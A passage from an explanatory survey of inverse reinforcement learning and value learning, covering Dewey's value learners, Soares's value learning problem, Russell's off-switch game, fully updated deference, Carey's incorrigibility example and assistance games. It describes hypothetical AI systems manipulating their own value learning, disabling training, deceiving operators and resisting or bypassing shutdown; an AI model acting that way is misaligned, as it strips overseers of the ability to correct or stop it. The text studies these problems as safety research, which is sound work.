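Learned costs were only one reason for LittleDog's success. *The Stanford LittleDog* describes the complete system and lists learned costs as one of its four main methods. The other three are for recovering from slips, planning smooth leg movements and learning to jump the front legs onto a step. In 80 runs over four terrains, the robot succeeded 97.5% of the time. Without the procedure that detects a loss of balance and replans, it succeeded only 46.25% of the time.

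Abbeel and others also used apprenticeship learning for driving in car parks. A driver demonstrated a style in one car park, and the algorithm learned how to weigh the path's smoothness and curvature, its distance from obstacles and its alignment with the car park's main directions. The planner then used those weights in a different car park. As in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 simulator, the algorithm could learn from either a careful driver or a sloppy one.

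### Imitation without a reward

Much of robotics has since gone back to copying actions, and many of the most capable robot systems now use large neural networks trained mainly to imitate recorded demonstrations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* noted in 2023 that methods of this kind were attracting more attention, but Google Maps had a practical reason not to use one. It can calculate the reward for every road connection once, store the results, and run a fast route search for each request. A learned policy would have to make a new decision at every junction for every request. The same table of rewards also works for all destinations, so there is no need to store separate actions for each one.

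This advantage depends on a reliable map and a fast planner. Engineers building a robot arm to fold laundry have neither, and they usually want the skill itself, so they have less reason to infer a reward first.

### Checking the reward itself

None of these studies of real people could compare the inferred reward with the true one. They measured predicted routes, position errors, crossing times and falls.

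Researchers can compare a learned reward with the true one in simulation, where they choose the true reward themselves, but even there they often test only the resulting policy. Kolter and colleagues gave random rewards to a grid of 100 rooms, trained their method on some layouts, and measured how much reward its policies lost on 25 new layouts. Their two-level method did better than ordinary apprenticeship learning when there were few demonstrations, but worse when there were many, because the ordinary method could plan over the whole grid at once.

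With real people, the closest substitute is to test the learned reward in a new place. Google's researchers tested each region's model on trips in other regions, where it predicted routes less well. They concluded that drivers' preferences differ by region. That may be right, but the models could also do worse elsewhere if drivers everywhere wanted the same things and a feature such as a low speed limit coincided with different road conditions in Cairo and Cologne.

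## How learning human values became a named research problem, 2011 to 2016

"Value learning" began as a theoretical design for a machine far more intelligent than its makers, and it did not involve IRL. Earlier writers had mostly asked what goal to give such a machine. One proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, was roughly that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* dates most of these proposals from 2004 to 2010. It credits Daniel Dewey with suggesting in 2011 that the machine should consider many possible sets of values and weigh each by its likelihood.

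### A machine that is unsure of its goal

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) started from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine would repeatedly improve itself. How well the future served people would then depend on the machine's goals. Dewey objected to building such a machine by reinforcement learning, because its only goal would be to maximise its expected reward.

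Dewey worked in the tradition of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Let h be a complete history of everything the agent does and observes, and let P(h | past, a) be the probability of that history given the past and the next action, a. A reward-maximising agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_{t} r_t(h)$$

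where r_t(h) is the reward it receives at step t. These rewards are signals that reach the agent from outside, as camera images do. An agent that seized control of whatever sends the signals would get a perfect score, whatever else happened in the world.

A value learner has no such signal as its goal. It has a set of possible utility functions, each of which gives a score to every complete history. It also has a rule, P(U | h), for how much weight each utility function U deserves in light of what happened in h. It picks the action with the highest value of

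$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to your wanting it at home and 40% to your wanting it at work, and the right delivery is worth 1. Flying straight to your home has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can ask first, the delay reduces the value by 0.1, but the drone will know where to go, so its expected utility is 0.9. It therefore asks, although nobody programmed it to value questions.

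Whether the drone asks an honest question depends on its rule for weighing evidence. Suppose your home is so far away that the sandwich arrives cold and is worth only 0.5 there. An honest question now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the rule takes every answer at face value, a leading question that always gets the answer "work" is worth 0.9, so the drone asks that instead. If the rule ignores answers that the drone has engineered, the leading question is worth only 0.3, and the drone asks the honest one. Armstrong (2015) analysed this kind of problem in *Motivated Value Selection*. A machine that is still learning its values already has some, and these can give it a reason to manipulate the learning. Armstrong worked out when this happens for some types of agent and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

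Dewey wrote that a value learner could learn any utility function if its designers gave it "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". He did not supply a rule for what counts as evidence, and finding one is most of the problem of learning human values.

### Where IRL fits

Tyler (2011) already used the term "value-learners" in the abstract of a draft posted to an online discussion group that April. One reader complained that the draft never mentioned reinforcement learning or any research on it. The published abstract does discuss reinforcement learning, but none of the paper's eight references is about IRL.

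Even so, IRL offers the kind of rule that Dewey left open. Bayesian IRL, then four years old, could set the weights P(U | h) from a person's recorded actions. Suppose the drone sees you walking towards your office at noon. If people who want lunch at work do this 80% of the time, and people who want it at home do it 20% of the time, the weight on "work" rises from 40% to 73%. But somebody has to supply the 80% and the 20%, which describe how people act on what they want.

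*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists three things that the designers of an agent like Dewey's must specify: a way to represent the world, a prior over utility functions, and a "value-learning model" that relates utility functions to observations. IRL provides one such model by assuming that people choose well, or nearly so. In robotics and route planning, engineers had supplied the first two by hand, as a road map or a list of features, but nobody had a comparable list for everything people care about.

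### Soares's value learning problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made learning human values a named research problem. In January 2015, it announced a paper by Nate Soares as the last of six reports explaining its research agenda (*New report*, 2015).

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) begins with a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. This goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. The system might understand that its operators would object, but understanding what they intended wouldn't give it a motive to comply. Similarly, people use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

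In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a machine to produce as much of it as possible. Soares points out that such a machine would score highest by making huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. If the designers required real people, it could drug them, and if they banned drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Adding more rules by hand does not solve this problem, because each rule closes one route to a high score without changing what the machine is trying to maximise. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

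Nobody can write down a rule for recognising a cat in a video, but engineers can train a program to do it from labelled examples. Similar training might teach a system to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Soares calls this inductive value learning and doubts that it would be enough. A half-trained system that gives animatronic figures its top rating may predict that more training would lower that rating. Judged by its current ratings, its best move is then to disable its own training. Dewey's value learner avoids this problem in principle, but only if its rule for weighing evidence is sound. It judges each possible future by the evidence that future would contain, so it gains nothing by cutting off the evidence.

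The labels can also stop matching anything in the system's model of the world as it learns more. In Soares's example, programmers want a machine to make diamond and label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later switches to a model of physics based on protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer identify anything as a "carbon atom" and so become indifferent between almost all outcomes.

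Training examples also leave out what everybody takes for granted. Pictures of happy people labelled "good" and suffering people labelled "bad" don't show that a happy-looking figure must have a brain to count as a happy person. The system could ask about unclear cases, but Soares imagines it asking about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, and not asking about brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

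A system with a good model of people could infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares used the term "do what I mean" architecture for a system that models its operators, extracts their preferences and acts on them, and said that IRL can be viewed as one. Such a system might capture the full complexity of human values without anyone writing them down or assembling a perfect set of examples. Soares thought this approach was critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on, and suggested more work on IRL as one possible start.

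He also thought existing versions of IRL did not capture the whole problem. Suppose an operator asks the system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. If preferences are only about what the operator observes, this may count as the better result. The mathematics of an MDP does not make this mistake inevitable, because the reward can depend on whether the friend is really safe. But an operator who believes the report will behave as if the friend were safe, and a system that learns only from this behaviour would not detect the deception.

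The system might also change its operators so that their preferences are easier to satisfy, as the drone did with its leading question. Soares notes that forbidding all influence would not solve this, because every question the system asks affects the person who answers it.

### The open letter and two agendas

Russell, who posed IRL, and Dewey, who proposed value learners, wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with Tegmark (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The article, which AI Magazine first published in 2015, sets out the research programme behind an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. It covers topics ranging from unemployment to autonomous weapons and mentions IRL in one sentence.

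That sentence comes in a discussion of how to make sure that a system meeting its formal requirements also does what people want. Russell and colleagues doubted that anyone could write out human preferences for a powerful, general system. Even a literal translation of the law into a utility function would be unsatisfactory, because lawmakers rely on interpreters who already share their background values. A very capable system trained with rewards may manipulate its reward signal. They therefore wanted research on systems that learn values while running, and wrote cautiously that IRL "may offer a viable approach". They described it as inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational" actor, which people may not be, and also mentioned methods that make other assumptions about how people think.

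In 2016 two research agendas gave IRL smaller roles. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems that researchers could test on the machine learning systems of the time, and used a cleaning robot as their main example. The robot might interfere with its own reward, for instance by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. One possible defence is to learn the reward from demonstrations with IRL and freeze it before the robot starts work, but the robot cannot correct it later. Demonstrations can also reduce the need for risky exploration.

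Amodei and colleagues relied more on evaluations than on demonstrations to teach a robot what its user wants. Their ideal objective was how happy the user would be after examining the robot's work for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every attempt, so they suggested that the robot learn from a few detailed evaluations and many quicker substitutes. It might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed verdict well, and that checking for visible dirt is quicker still and also useful. They discussed the new game version of IRL only as a way to avoid side effects, and thought practical versions were a long way off.

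Taylor and colleagues were more critical in MIRI's machine-learning agenda. They credited IRL with human-level helicopter control, but warned that it might not scale safely. IRL assumes that demonstrators are optimising a reward, when people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". They also expected a learned reward to fail when a machine maximised it. For example, a machine that had learned the concept of a screwdriver from examples might make extremely small ones, because they are cheap to make and still fit the concept.

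One remedy they considered was a learner that keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence, acts only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks a person. In the earlier three-state task, where the agent always goes to B, this learner would ask whether the agent prefers A or C before choosing between them. This is a sensible approach when different rewards explain the same behaviour, but it fails if none of the hypotheses is right. In 2016, efficient algorithms of this kind existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

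### Three meanings of "values"

These papers used similar language for three different things a machine might learn. The first is the reward for a task, which for a drone delivering a sandwich means getting it to the right address intact. The second is your preferences, including whether you wanted a sandwich at all and how much noise you would tolerate to get one. The third is what you would endorse on reflection, such as whether you would still eat ham after thinking carefully about farming.

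| Work | What the machine should learn | Role of IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey | Any utility function for which designers can say what counts as evidence | None |
| Soares | Concrete goals, operators' preferences, and what operators would want with more knowledge and time to think | A possible start on learning preferences |
| Russell and colleagues | People's values and preferences | A possible method |
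| Amodei and colleagues | The task the designer had in mind | A tool for fixing rewards and limiting exploration |
| Taylor and colleagues | Operators' intended goals, or what a trusted person would do after thinking about it | A method with a faulty assumption |

The difference between learning tasks, preferences and values matters because behaviour is better evidence for some of these than for others. A good demonstration shows directly how to do a task. Choices reveal preferences to the extent that people know their options and choose well. But someone who would give up ham after thinking about it, and hasn't yet thought about it, still buys ham. A method that infers values from these purchases gets the person's values wrong even if it gets their preferences exactly right.

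Soares distinguished the three and said that a "do what I mean" system might be enough for concrete goals but not for questions on which the operators don't know what they intend. A system could try to predict what they would conclude after hearing many moral arguments. However, a powerful search for persuasive arguments might find invalid ones that still persuade people, who could not then reliably label them as invalid.

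Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, argued that the standard concept of preference is not enough to define human values. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), he drew on reinforcement learning theory, emotion research and moral psychology to define human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Because a situation's value in this sense depends partly on what it is likely to lead to, a person's values could change when the world changes, even if the underlying rewards stayed the same. Most IRL methods try to infer those underlying rewards, so their target would differ from human values as Sotala defines them.

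### The definition since then

Later writers tried to narrow the term. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the "ambitious" version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that simple utility functions hide how values relate to one another, and that a machine should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if a person exercises for their health, a machine might guess that they also care about sleep without ever seeing them go to bed early.

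Work on AIXI-style agents has also continued. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider range of utility functions over histories. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies, so Wyeth and Hutter have to decide how to score a history in such cases. This clarifies what kinds of goals such an agent can have, which is a separate question from how it could learn a person's goals.

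Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that is much closer to IRL. They start with a list of named values. For a driver, these might include saving time and limiting pollution. Each value i has its own reward function, Rᵢ, which measures how well an action in a given state serves that value. A person's "value system" is the set of weights w that combines them:

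$$R_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

This looks like the weighted features of apprenticeship learning, but the machine has to learn what each value means in practice as well as the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both from demonstrations and comparisons between behaviours. They test their methods on simulated firefighting and on route choice in a network based on Shanghai's roads. The weights were harder to learn in the road network because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the cleanest, a driver who takes it gives little evidence of whether speed or cleanliness matters more to them.

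Their definition covers how a person currently prioritizes values that somebody has already listed. It does not include identifying those values or predicting how the person's priorities would change on reflection. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no proposal yet addresses the whole problem that Soares named.

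## Stuart Russell's programme for provably beneficial AI

Russell, who had asked in 1998 what reward a foraging bee is maximising, began to argue publicly in 2014 that AI researchers had the wrong goal. He soon proposed that they instead build machines that serve human preferences, are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. This made IRL part of a plan for keeping control of machines more capable than people.

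### From a warning to a research centre

In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell wrote that the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", whether or not machines became conscious. Quality here means a high score on a utility function that may not match human values. A capable system would also try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Russell later explained why a system would try to stay in operation by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

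Stuart Russell thought regulating basic research would be misguided, according to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks. He wanted the field itself to change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He pointed out that fusion researchers already treat containment as part of their job.

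IRL got one sentence in Russell's 2015 article with Dewey and Tegmark, but it was central to his 2016 slides, *AI: The Story So Far*. In them he presented IRL as the way to align a machine's values with a person's, and wrote that the algorithms and theorems were "already in place". This overstated what the theorems had shown, since Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered a learner's performance and not whether it had found the demonstrator's true reward. The corresponding slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, from January 2017, omits the line.

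In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Its main funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, gave $5,555,550 over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). At the launch, Russell said that keeping AI under human control would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions" (quoted on a research group's blog, TerraSwarm, 2016).

Russell made the case to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In it, he recalls that the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. The textbook's first three editions assumed that designers give a system its objective. The fourth, published in 2020, dropped that assumption and allowed for a system that is uncertain about what the people it works for want.

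### Three principles

In his 2016 and 2017 slides, Russell states the programme as "three simple ideas". A robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values. The robot is initially uncertain what those values are. The best source of information about them is human behaviour.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replaced the word "values" with "preferences", after critics had asked whose values he planned to install and what gave him the right to choose them. In a passage reproduced in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he meant "value" in the economist's sense of how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He wanted machines to predict which life each person would prefer, with a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth if necessary. The change also narrows the aim. Of the three things distinguished in the previous section, Russell's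 machine learns preferences, and he mostly leaves moral dilemmas for people to argue about.

**Serving only human preferences** raises the problem of what to do when people's preferences conflict. Russell told Gardels that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect their differences, and that any decision-maker has to make trade-offs in such cases. But adding utilities requires a common scale, and the units of a person's reward can't be inferred from their behaviour. The choice of scale makes no difference when a machine serves one person, but it can change what the machine does when it serves two.

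The principle as worded also doesn't rule out a machine changing people to make them easier to satisfy, which is Soares's worry. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said that one of the major philosophical problems for his approach is that preferences can change.

Initial uncertainty about the reward makes no difference in an ordinary Markov decision process, because the planner can use the average of the possible rewards. It changes behaviour only if the machine expects to learn more about the reward before it acts. The true reward must also be among the possibilities the machine considers, since no evidence will lead it to one it has ruled out from the start.

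An advantage of learning from behaviour is that evidence is plentiful. Russell counted a reward signal as behaviour too. In the 2017 slides, when a person presses a button to reward a robot, the press is information about the true reward, not the reward itself. A robot that seizes the button therefore gains nothing and loses a source of information, which deals with the problem Dewey had raised about reward-maximising agents.

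The evidence is hard to interpret. The same slides describe people as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous". Even faultless behaviour can leave a person's goal uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what one action can reveal when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a guest either wants only tea or is equally happy with tea and coffee, and a robot thinks these equally likely. If the guest picks tea, the probability that they want only tea rises only to two thirds, even if they never choose by mistake.

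### The off-switch game

The clearest result of the programme is about whether a machine will let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among them, modelled a robot that is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

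$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A rational person who knows the true value will allow the action if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot therefore does best to leave its off switch working.

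The robot's reason to wait for the person depends on the person's decision carrying information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's value, leaving itself exposed would be worth only 0.5, and it would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

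If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, good actions that the person allows contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3, and bad ones allowed by mistake subtract 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6. Waiting is still the best option, with an expected value of 5.7. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by waiting.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
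|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to the fallible person once it is more than about 94.7% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

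Here C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's responsiveness to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's interventions were random.

A robot that doesn't defer may be working correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. Designers could make a robot safer by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, but it would then be of little use. The loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between safety and usefulness.

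### What happens when the robot has learned enough

The best-known objection came from MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to reduce its uncertainty, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has that reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act.

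The off-switch game does not let the robot block its off switch, study the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then decide for itself. In the example above, this option is worth 7 if studying carries no penalty, compared with 5.7 for waiting for a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap. The robot in their model learns only from the person's decision about the switch, and they write that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn, and then choose.

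If the robot learns correctly, the person benefits too, since both receive the payoff of 7. The danger is that a robot could study people carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion about what they want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the deliberately absurd example of an AI that believes people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people rush to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour and carries on.

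Russell replied on the same blog that such an AI could exist only if somebody gave it a prior with zero probability on everything else people might want. With a reasonable prior, it would ask permission and act cautiously while it learned. Continuing to observe is also an action people might object to, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line, so an uncertain machine would ask about that too. He also argued that if its final estimate of human utility were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable benefit.

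Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when more information is no longer worth the time and resources needed to get it, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would by then have settled on values far from what people value. He agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so looking for one is progress. But he saw no progress on the off switch, because a machine with a faulty rule would resist attempts to correct the rule.

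Russell's 99.9% figure is the weakest part of his reply. It is true by definition if "0.1% off" refers to the benefit people receive, but if it refers to the contents of the utility function, the loss could be total. For example, a function that covered 999 of the 1,000 things people need but left out breathable air would be a disaster. Russell himself warned, in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that when a utility function omits some human values, the best policy often pushes those values to extremes.

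Russell's argument about the prior is stronger. The blog concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected, and this seems right. If designers can write a prior and a model of human behaviour that lead to roughly the right preferences, the machine needs an off switch less and less as it learns. If they can't, the machine's uncertainty gives people time in which they may notice the fault and fix it, but only while the machine still expects to learn from being corrected.

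### Faulty designs and misleading answers

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed how an ordinary programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In the example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes the −50 look like +54. This robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the person wants, so no instruction gives it a reason to stop. Averaged over all robots, the resulting losses are 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5, which is more than a working robot can ever gain.

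A shutdown command helps if the robot is programmed to obey it automatically, but not if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. With automatic obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the person can stop it, if it is able to. Rewarding robots for shutting down makes those that work correctly shut down too.

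Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is still true, but it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about the reward. People need an off switch most when something in the design is wrong. Carey therefore recommended a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. He thought this could be compatible with value learning.

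The human end of the game can fail as well. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers truthfully, asking is worth 40.5. If her answer misleads Rob with probability ε, because she misspeaks or deceives herself about what she wants, asking is worth

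$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth notes that listening to Alice's answer and then ignoring it would be no improvement.

One can reply that Rob is right to go ahead, since a "no" from Alice is then quite likely to be a mistake. Neth grants that this is rational given Rob's prior. But Russell's programme began from the problem that the right objective is hard to write down, and the right prior may be just as hard. A wrong prior hardly matters for a hotel room, but it matters more in another case from the book, where a machine is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

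### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

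| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the person's goals exactly, and serves a perfectly rational person, still bypasses the off switch half the time.

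Here the person benefits when the assistant bypasses them, but someone who doesn't know what the assistant knows can't easily tell this from harmful disobedience. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing useful that the person doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing useful that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often, so a designer can't assume that informing the person better will make the assistant more obedient.

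### What "provably" covers

In the January 2017 slides, Russell explained what he meant by "provably beneficial". Researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the person is better off with the robot than without it. They also gradually make the problem more realistic. Russell called the statement to be proved the "desired theorem", so it was a goal and not yet a result. In 2024 he similarly said he hoped that people would be happy with what such machines did, and thought this was provable "under certain assumptions".

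The off-switch theorem applies to a model with one person, one robot and one decision. It assumes that the two share a payoff, the robot's beliefs are sound, the person knows what the action is worth and chooses rationally, and asking does not reduce the payoff. In the example where the robot is 90% sure, waiting for a rational person is worth 9 and acting is worth 7, so the robot stops asking if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 2. The theorem does not show that any particular software plays this game. On Astral Codex Ten, Russell accepted that nobody knew how to make deep-learning systems play it, though he pointed out that other kinds of AI exist and that future systems may combine them with deep learning.

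Neth describes the choice of assumptions as a dilemma, because strong assumptions give interesting guarantees about machines that may never exist, while weak ones cover realistic machines but guarantee little. This is a fair description of the results so far, but the work is still worth continuing, since designers can at least learn what to check from a theorem that fails when one assumption changes.

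Russell has since called for a second kind of proof, about what software does rather than its motives. In his 2024 talk he said that "safe" is too vague to prove, and proposed that developers show that their systems will not cross specific red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Hardware could block any program without a checkable proof. Such proofs don't require a theory of human preferences, so they don't require IRL. He said that machines that learn what people want in the way he proposes were still "some distance away" from replacing ChatGPT.

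### Russell's position in 2025 and 2026

In 2014 Russell relied on researchers to change their own goals, but in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he put the acceptable chance of human extinction from AI at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He told Handelsblatt, in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), that companies should have to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people, but again admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that by October 2026 he wanted governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft.

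In the same report, Russell says he regrets having used the word "alignment", because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. This is consistent with his second principle, but he now puts it more strongly than in the slides of 2016 and 2017, which described the robot as "initially" uncertain. In November 2026, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he wants AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and to put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's when they lack information.

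Lasting uncertainty would not by itself answer Yudkowsky's objection. A machine has a reason to defer only while it expects to learn something from people's decisions that it couldn't learn as well on its own.

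## Observing a person's reward and serving it: assistance games

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a machine that helps someone through a whole task has to keep learning what they want as it works. The person can make that learning easier or harder. A simple plan for using IRL in alignment ignored this. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the plan as running IRL on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise the resulting reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward and act on it.

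One flaw is that the robot would adopt the person's reward as its own. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, so that it tries to get coffee for the person.

The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would stop to explain these things, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup, but standard IRL doesn't model either behavior.

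### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the observer and the expert with two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP, but each player has its own set of actions. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At every step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

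The person's policy can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can depend only on what has happened. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but the robot learns because it can help more once it knows θ, and the person teaches for the same reason. In a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, an assistant also had to infer a hidden goal, but the model treated the person as part of the environment, so the person had no reason to teach.

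Games in which players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP with part of the state hidden. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "slice bread if you want a sandwich, chop tomatoes if you want soup". The person follows the rule, and the resulting action is evidence about θ.

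Because θ is the only thing hidden from the robot, the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ. It can forget the rest of the history without losing any reward.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example in the same paper shows why a person might not want to act like an expert. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

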